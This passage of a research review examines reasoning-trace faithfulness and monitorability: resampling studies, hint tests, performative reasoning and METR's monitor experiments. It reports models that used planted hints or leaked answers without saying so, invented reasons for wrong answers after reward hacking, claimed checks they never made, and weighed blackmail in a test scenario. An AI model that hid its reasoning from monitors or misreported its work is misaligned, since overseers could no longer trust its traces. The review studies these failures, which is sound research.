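Earlier studies of reasoning traces often inserted sentences written by hand or by another model. Such edits are off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write them at that point. To make on-policy edits, which the model could plausibly have written there, Macar and colleagues sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or concern about ethics. They compared these with handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in other traces.

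In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy edits mostly had small effects on the final decision. On-policy edits had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers also classified the text immediately after each edit. The table gives the percentage of edits that the model ignored and the percentage after which it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

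| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On the blackmail task, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. One reason is that resampled sentences fit the context. In one trace, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" comes right after a clear fact from an email, that only Kyle can start the wipe. The sentence expresses doubt where there is nothing to doubt, and the model continues as before. In another trace, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence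 is "However, that's speculative". The model then drops the idea and considers writing to the board.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because the resampled sentence is a better objection as well as a more probable one. A person who read the trace carefully might have written something just as effective. Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences, but these had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence probable does not seem to be enough. The advantage of resampled sentences may not extend to mathematics, where the model ignored them more often than any other kind. But they also had the highest average score there for the strength of their immediate effect, 3.84 out of 5 against 3.49 for handwritten sentences, so the evidence is mixed.

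If models often ignore or correct text they would not have written, studies based on such text will underestimate how much the trace matters. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers edited the traces of nine open-weight models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Some edits inserted a faulty step or a made-up mathematical fact. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another topic. After each edit, the model continued the trace eight times. Most models gave the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. The two strongest models still did so on more than 99% of problems after five faulty steps with some reasoning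 in between.

The models may still depend on their traces, even though they recovered from the insertions. The researchers included only problems that every model had already solved, so the models were well able to recover, whereas Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the outcome was uncertain. The models also recovered in writing. One model, working on a problem about a two-digit number, wrote that the inserted passage was about slavery and the Civil War, then returned to the problem. Even without counting the inserted text, traces with a Wikipedia paragraph were on average 54% longer than the originals in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 665% longer in the 1.5B version. The inserted text therefore affected the trace, and the later text undid its effect on the answer.

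Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from edits to their reasoning. They normally made up about 15% of sentences, became much more common just after an edit, and then returned to normal within about five sentences. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early edit that switched to an unrelated topic raised the share of problems on which the models recovered by about 20 percentage points. For the other kinds of early edit, the gain was about three points or less.

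Paraphrasing the trace while keeping its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Another model rewrote everything up to the chosen point in more confident language. Afterwards, only 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, and seven of the nine models produced shorter reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of doubt. That is plausible, but a paraphrase also changes many other things about the text, and adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised accuracy by only three points on the logic problems. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for counterfactual importance, which treats two sentences with the same meaning as interchangeable.

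An error in a model's check of its own reasoning could do more harm than an error in an ordinary step, which a later check may catch. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* reports a study of both gpt-oss models on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, which they solved about 95% of the time at high effort. The researchers identified six patterns in the traces, including systematic search, analogy and human-like strategic planning. They then edited the passages in which a model checked its own strategic reasoning, correcting wrong checks and corrupting right ones. Both kinds of edit affected the accuracy of the final solution.

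This study also examined which parts of the network cause a model to check its work. The gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small number of experts had a strong causal effect on checking, and the researchers could make a model check its work by adding a combination of those experts' outputs. The study therefore gives evidence that these experts affect whether the model writes a check, and that the written check affects the answer.

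### Cheaper ways to find important steps

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts for each sentence, and their average trace had 144 sentences, so analysing one trace took 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout runs for half the length of the trace, that is about 30 million tokens to analyse a response of about 4,200 tokens.

To explain what a model tends to do, rather than one particular trace, researchers can take fewer rollouts per sentence and spread them across many traces. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which was asked to decide whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, took one rollout from the start of each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. This let them estimate the average effect of each group, but not the effect of any single sentence. When a trace included a sentence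 to the effect that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, the chance of a "yes" rose by up to 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A study that looked only at correlations would have ranked it among the most important sentences, because it came before a "no" 99% of the time.

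Other methods avoid rollouts. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate how much each part of a trace affects the probability of the text that follows it. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. However, the method analyses only a given trace, whereas resampling also shows what the model might have written instead.

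Another option is to train a probe to predict importance from activations. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this for five reasoning models on mathematics problems. They defined a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer when they deleted it and kept the others. To find these steps, they deleted steps one at a time and made the model answer from what was left, accepting a deletion if at least four of five sampled answers were still correct. The model also had to assign the shortened trace a fairly high probability, which ruled out traces containing only the answer.

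Only 18% to 31% of the steps remained after this process, in which Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps in an order based on how strongly each one influenced later steps inside the network. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%, and for one model on one dataset it left fewer steps than the influence-based order. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, similarly found that a small subset of steps drives the answer, and they call the rest "decorative". That word calls for caution, because the similar results from the two deletion orders suggest that several different small sets of steps can support the same answer, so a step that is unnecessary in one set may be necessary in another.

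Their probes identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probes used activations at the step itself, before the model had written anything that relied on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no more than 60% from reading the text. This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled steps and gave Gemini only instructions. But a text classifier trained on the same labels still did worse than the probes, so the activations seem to contain something that is hard to get from the words. The researchers also left borderline steps out of the test, which probably made it easier.

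Measuring importance by deletion can give the opposite result to resampling. If a researcher deleted the sentence proposing to convert 66666 to decimal but left the conversion in place, the model would still have 419,430 and would probably answer 19. The sentence would then count as unimportant, even though it has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The results differ because resampling also regenerates the text that follows, which tests whether the model would have done the conversion without the proposal. A probe trained on one definition of importance therefore can't be used to measure the other.

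*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports probes that use a model's activations to predict importance scores obtained by resampling. Their success does not establish the paper's claim that the scores reflect genuine properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement. Plans score higher than calculations, and the sentence classifier that Bogdan and colleagues trained shows that plans can be identified from activations. A probe could therefore predict the scores fairly well just by recognising plans, even if the similarity filter had inflated the scores. The probes could still be useful for choosing where to run rollouts.

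### Sentences as units

All of these results depend on how the researchers divide up a trace. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. Von Recum and colleagues instead divided traces at blank lines. But a single sentence can also combine steps. In the trace about 66666, sentence 12 suggests both converting the number and checking for leading zeros, so one score for the sentence can't show what each suggestion contributed. Sentence 13 also gets the credit for the idea of converting the number, although sentence 12 had already suggested it.

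Some influences are also too gradual to show up in any one sentence. Macar and colleagues found that a hint's effect on the answer usually builds up over the whole trace. In other cases, the model repeats a step. For example, it calculates the decimal value of 66666 twice, so either calculation would look unnecessary if a researcher deleted it alone, even though the model's route to 19 needs one of them.

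## Whether the written reasoning states what caused the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the factors that caused the answer. People often confuse it with how convincing the trace is, how much the answer depends on it, or how much an observer can learn from it. For example, a sentence in a trace can change the answer without explaining why the model gave it.

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher then adds a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model now argues for B without mentioning the professor. The argument may be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, but it is unfaithful because it omits the remark that changed the model's answer. Written reasoning can also be faithful but implausible, for example when it fully shows the mistake that led to a wrong answer.

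The argument for B may also affect the answer. If the researcher pasted it into a prompt without the professor and the model still answered B, the text would be affecting the answer even though it doesn't mention the professor's influence. In the opposite case, the model truthfully writes that it will follow the professor, but the sentence has no effect because the model would have answered B without writing anything. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic noted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

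Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an invented example in which the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve its problem, writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is false, but any reader can tell that the answer didn't come from solving the problem. Even a perfectly faithful trace is not much use to a monitor who reads only English if the trace is in Chinese.

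### The hint test

Researchers usually can't check faithfulness directly, because they don't know what caused the answer. The hint test gets around this by planting a cause:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to that option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the cue.

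The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 whose traces acknowledge the cue. If a cue changes 200 of 1,000 answers and 50 of those 200 traces mention it, the rate is 50/200, or 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that predate reasoning training. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist describes this as approximately holding the reasoning constant while the answer changes. That suggests the cue affects the answer by some route other than the reasoning. But the reasoning is constant only in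 that it never mentions the cue. An argument for B differs from an argument for C, so the cue could still have affected the answer through the written reasoning.

Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Averaged over all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. One type of prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave an answer and left it to decide whether to use the information. Claude mentioned this type of hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. For potentially harmful hints as a whole, The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives averages of 20% for Claude and 29% for R1, so the ranking of the two models depends on which hints a researcher includes. Unfaithful traces were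 longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic expected that training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems would make it rely more on its trace and therefore mention hints more often. The rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%. The training rewarded only the outcome, so mentioning a hint earned no direct reward.

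In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. This is an artificial case of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, and it often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right. The result is worrying because ordinary reinforcement learning produced this behaviour without anyone training the model to conceal anything. However, the model only had to copy an answer from the prompt, so it didn't need to write about the hint. If misconduct takes planning, the model might leave more evidence of it in its written reasoning.

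### Results from newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Hints in the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace presented its answer as depending on the hint. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

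R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. This doesn't show that R1 became more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit. In the hint about unauthorized access, Young told the model to use the information, whereas Anthropic left the choice open. Young also suggests that the company hosting R1 may have updated it, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

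A second scoring method shows how much the results depend on the judge. This method counted traces as faithful if they contained certain keywords, such as those referring to a professor's belief, and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
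| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor hint probably comes from traces that mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion. These traces are faithful only if mentioning the hint is enough. A reader would learn that the hint was there, but not that it changed the answer. Young compared the two methods with each other but didn't check either against human judgements, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

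Model size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are about the same size, but scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does. That may be right, but 12 models from nine developers are too few to separate the effects of training from other differences between developers.

Young also compared the traces with the answers that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers about 10,500 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93% of the traces and in none of the 819 answers. Reading the trace is therefore much more informative than reading the answer alone. It is less clear that models "suppress"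 the information, as Young puts it, because traces are usually much longer than answers. The keywords also included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain for other reasons.

Models may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which, on logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to write about.

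### Unfaithful traces without planted hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on natural questions, with no suggested answer in the prompt, by asking each question in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs. In one trace, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those traces, it argued that places on different continents can't be compared in this way. A reader might accept either trace alone, but together they suggest that the model was inclined to answer "no" and found an argument to fit.

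Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that group of questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

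GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Without extended reasoning, Claude's rate was 1.84%.

These rates aren't comparable with those from hint tests, because they are shares of all pairs, while hint tests count only the cases in which a known cause changed the answer. They also cover only one kind of cause, a leaning strong enough to reverse many answers. For the reasoning models, the few flagged pairs are themselves doubtful. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, several times the rate for R1, so some of R1's 18 or so flagged pairs may be bad questions.

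Another possibility is that changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. A trace that gives the wrong release date for a film could then faithfully report what the model recalled. In the typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in about half of the unfaithful pairs, which fits this explanation. But in 18% of pairs the model kept the facts and switched arguments, as in the river example, and differences in recall can't explain those. Probes could also partly detect the leaning before the model began to reason.

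They found a different problem in answers to the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One question asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, gave the correct answer, n = 1. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The trace contains no such examination, and the same model judged the step invalid when the researchers showed it the step in a separate chat. The claim of a careful check is misleading, but the rest of the trace may be accurate, since it shows that the model tried only one example and the model may really have guessed from that.

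### From omitted hints to untrustworthy traces

Many people take the hint results to show that traces can't be trusted. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The hint caused the answer to change.
2. The trace doesn't acknowledge the hint.
3. A trace that omits a cause of the answer misrepresents how the model reached it.
4. Models that omit hints in quizzes will also omit the causes that matter in serious cases, such as a plan to deceive a user.

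Hints change answers on average, but an individual answer can change by accident. An unsure model may choose a different option whenever the prompt changes slightly. If it happens to choose the hinted one and doesn't mention the hint, the test counts the trace as unfaithful, even though there was nothing to report. Young's data can be used to roughly estimate the size of this problem. One cue added no text and only moved the target answer to the first position, yet 186 answers changed to the target. If as many of the 650 changes after the "you answered this before" hint were accidental, and none of those traces mentioned the hint, then the share of the remaining traces that mentioned it would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. METR reduced this problem by using mathematics questions with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and keeping only those that the model had got wrong in all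 ten attempts.

It is also hard to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b as a judge, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the traces that did. Agreement was high because most traces didn't acknowledge the hint, so marking a trace that way was usually correct. When the researchers repeated their main comparisons using only traces that contained no words from the hint, the results still held.

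These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they don't fully account for the omissions. Even in the most favourable results, some models fail to acknowledge many hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases from earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints while using them, which makes their written reasoning false and not just incomplete.

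### Whether an omission is misleading

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint is a sign that a trace is incomplete, not that it is unfaithful. If so, a hint missing from one trace might appear in another. They sampled many traces for each question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, the probability reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, sampling more traces made little difference in these models.

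Gemma's figure could be high even if most traces didn't mention the professor. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but someone who read only one trace would miss the hint 87% of the time. Many traces that omit the hint do pass a different test, in which replacing the trace with three dots changes the answer. Passing shows that the trace affects the answer, which can also be true of an unfaithful trace.

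Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a certain prompt and trace. Then, averaging over questions,

direct effect = p(with hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, trace written with hint) − p(no hint, original trace)

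If the probability of the hinted answer were 0.10 with the plain prompt and original trace, 0.30 with the hinted prompt and original trace, and 0.35 with the plain prompt and new trace, the direct effect of the hint would be 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, so the hint had changed the reasoning in a way that changed the answer, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. Metadata that gave the answer had a mostly direct effect. In the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, its indirect effect was negative, meaning that the written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

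Macar and colleagues traced the indirect effect sentence by sentence. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each MMLU question 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts, and repeated this with one more sentence each time until they reached the end of the trace.

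As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of a trace written with a hint into a prompt without one, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually without a jump at any one sentence. It didn't immediately reject the reasoning as flawed. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The researchers call this pattern "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls and when it backtracks, and these changes add up.

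If they are right, a reader could check every sentence of such a trace without finding a lie. The experiment gives good evidence that the text carries the bias, but weaker evidence that the model was still settling on an answer as it wrote. A model that had already chosen its answer could also build the case for it gradually, and the text would become more convincing as it went on. The later part of the rise is unsurprising because a trace tends to state its conclusion near the end. Macar and colleagues point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which suggests that models don't simply adopt the hinted answer and then justify it. But that figure covers questions in general, and the hint worked on all 40 of the questions used here.

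Their study of Qwen3-8B's decisions about job candidates found a similar effect without an artificial hint. The résumé stayed the same, but the name changed between ones stereotypical of Black and White men and women. Traces in this kind of test almost never mention ethnicity or gender. Groups of similar sentences that called the candidate overqualified lowered the chance of an interview. Sentences that helped the candidate tended to appear more often for the Black woman than for the White man, with a correlation of 0.25.

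A separate statistical analysis suggested that the sentences in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision across eight résumés, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. This analysis was correlational, and the figure would be too high if some groups contained sentences that only announced the decision. Even so, the study shows why a missing cause can mislead. "Overqualified" may be a real reason for rejecting this candidate in this run, but the trace omits that the model would have been less likely to raise the objection if the name had been different. A reader can discover that only by comparing many traces.

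### Tasks that need written reasoning

Researchers have not yet shown that models would also omit the causes that matter in serious cases. A model can read a quiz hint such as "the answer is B" and answer B without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) restate their earlier argument about harder tasks. If a model can't do a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps must be somewhere in the text whenever it succeeds. Dangerous actions that need complicated planning should therefore leave evidence there.

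METR tested this by making the clues harder to use. It wrote 131 clues, some of which required arithmetic or solving a riddle in an email, and measured how well each model could work them out without written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B then tried mathematics problems that were too hard for them, with a clue in the prompt. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. The reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and METR thinks it may have mislabelled those three.

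This strongly supports the argument, but it depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passed if it showed the main steps of working out the clue, even if it never acknowledged that a clue existed. When METR required an acknowledgement, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. So when a model has to write out its working, the trace shows the main steps, but not necessarily where they came from or what they were for. For example, if a model has to draft a blackmail plan in writing, the trace will show the plan but may not show why the model made it.

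For many safety purposes, seeing a model's plan in its trace would be enough. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to judge whether the tested model had used a clue, giving o3 the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the tested model didn't need a trace to use it. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct and the same rates applied, a check of 10,000 runs would catch about ten real cases and raise about 380 false alarms.

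The test was also easier than many real cases. All the runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, so a correct answer without a proper solution was already suspicious. METR had to use a special prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models more likely to mention the clues. METR also tried prompts designed to make the models obscure their reasoning, and the results still held when these attempts were modest.

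Emmons and colleagues measured two things that a human monitor needs. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that the user would need to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated both on a scale from 0 to 4 for correct answers to hard questions, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages. Five reasoning models averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

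A trace can get a high coverage score without being faithful, and Emmons and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If a model copied an answer from a leaked key and then wrote out a complete proof, the trace could get full marks for coverage. The argument from necessity rules this out only when the model couldn't have reached the answer without the proof. Researchers have to check that condition again for each new model, because a stronger model may be able to do the same task without writing out its reasoning.

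## Whether the model has settled on its answer before it finishes writing

A model may write a long reasoning trace even for a question it could answer without one. Early commitment means the model has settled on its final answer well before the trace ends. If the text after that point still reads as deliberation, it is performative reasoning.

People who say that a model has "already decided" may be making any of three claims:

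- The answer is readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The answer is available, meaning that the model would give it if someone stopped the trace and made it answer.
- The remaining text is redundant, meaning that it makes no difference to the answer.

The text a model has yet to write can still affect its final answer, even when a probe can already read an answer from its activations. Suppose a model's first guess is also its final answer on 90% of questions. A probe that reads the guess will predict the final answer with 90% accuracy before the model has written anything, but on the other 10% of questions, what the model writes changes the answer.

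In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a change of this kind in DeepSeek's R1. The model had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. From the start, a probe favoured option B, which fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about a difference between the two versions of Python, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

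### Three ways to predict the answer

Boppana and colleagues tested R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. Most questions in MMLU-Redux, a checked version of MMLU, need only recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 of the hardest GPQA science questions, which usually take several steps. At many points in each trace, the researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They applied a probe to the activations, made the model choose a letter immediately (forced answering), and had a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) predict the answer from only the text so far.

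On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. Averaged over all positions, the best probe for R1 was 88.0% accurate. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates.

To quantify this, the researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace, then took the difference between the monitor's rate and the rate for the probe or forced answering. A large difference means that the probe or forced answering could recover the answer before it was apparent from the text.

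| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on hard questions is still about half its gap on easy ones. The measure also compares only how fast accuracy rises. If a probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 10% to 50%, the score would be zero even though the probe was 40 points ahead throughout. On GPQA, the probe and forced answering were still somewhat ahead of the monitor.

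The gap also depends on the instructions given to the monitor, Gemini, which was told not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" unless the text showed a clear leaning. A large gap therefore shows that the trace didn't yet show a clear preference. An observer might still have guessed the answer, since Gemini could probably have answered many of the MMLU questions without any trace. Goodfire's summary page for *Reasoning Theater* adds that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception, since training doesn't require the model to write its conclusion early in the trace.

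If easy questions produce more performative reasoning, a small model should show less of it than a large one on the same questions, because they are harder for it. The results for smaller models distilled from R1 fit this. Average probe accuracy on MMLU was 55.4% for the 1.5B model, 73.4% for the 32B model and 88.0% for the full R1. But the comparison is rough, because many of the probes for the 14B and 32B models failed to learn anything, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

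### Why the probe has to read many tokens

An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activation of one token, was only 31.9% accurate on the MMLU traces, where random guessing would give 25%. The probe that reached 88.0% was an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far. In its basic form, it gives each token t a weight and then computes a score for each option c:

weight(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(s)), summed over all tokens s so far

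score(c) = Σ weight(t) · (v(c) · h(t)), summed over all tokens t so far

Here h(t) is the activation at token t, and training sets the vectors q and v(c). The vector q determines which tokens to read, and v(c) determines what counts as evidence for option c.

Boppana and colleagues used a single linear probe for every position in the trace. This works only if every token's activation contains the answer in the same form, which apparently isn't the case. A token in the middle of a phrase may contain little except what the model needs to continue the phrase, while a token at the end of a judgement about option B may contain a lot about the answer. The attention probe can give nearly all its weight to tokens like the second one. Linear probes can still work well when each one always reads the same position.

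The attention probe's success at step 50 therefore shows that the answer was readable somewhere in the prompt or the first 50 steps, but not that the model had combined that information into a decision, because the probe might be doing some of the combining. The researchers tried to rule this out by training an identical probe on random answers. That probe scored 28.2%, close to chance. This control is weak because no probe, however powerful, could learn to predict new answers from random ones. The attention probe's simplicity is better evidence that it isn't solving the questions.

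### Backtracking and stopping early

R1 and gpt-oss-120b reconsidered less often when a probe was confident of their answer throughout, which suggests that words like "Wait" and "Actually" are not just part of a performance. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence in an answer was at least 90% from start to finish. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces. Those 215 had 2.0 labelled steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

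These steps are about twice as common when the probe is less confident, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but that claim is too strong if the rate falls only by half when the probe is more confident.

The timing is even less clear. The researchers checked whether a labelled step was more likely in the ten steps after a sharp change in the probe's confidence. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after such a change on MMLU, but not on GPQA. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers included and how large a change they counted as sharp. A "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but poor evidence that its answer changed at that moment.

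The researchers also tested stopping the trace once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer. For R1, this saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, it saved 61% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 94.9% of the accuracy, and it saved 26% on GPQA and kept 98.2%.

These savings are large, but the lost accuracy on MMLU also matters for whether the model had settled on its answer. If a model got 90% of the questions right with its full reasoning, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy would mean getting 87% right. So the text that the researchers cut off had, on balance, been improving answers, even on the questions where reasoning looked most performative. Goodfire points out that a model can rationally keep reasoning while it is confident, if accuracy is all that counts.

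### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the models' answers before they started writing their reasoning. They used five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

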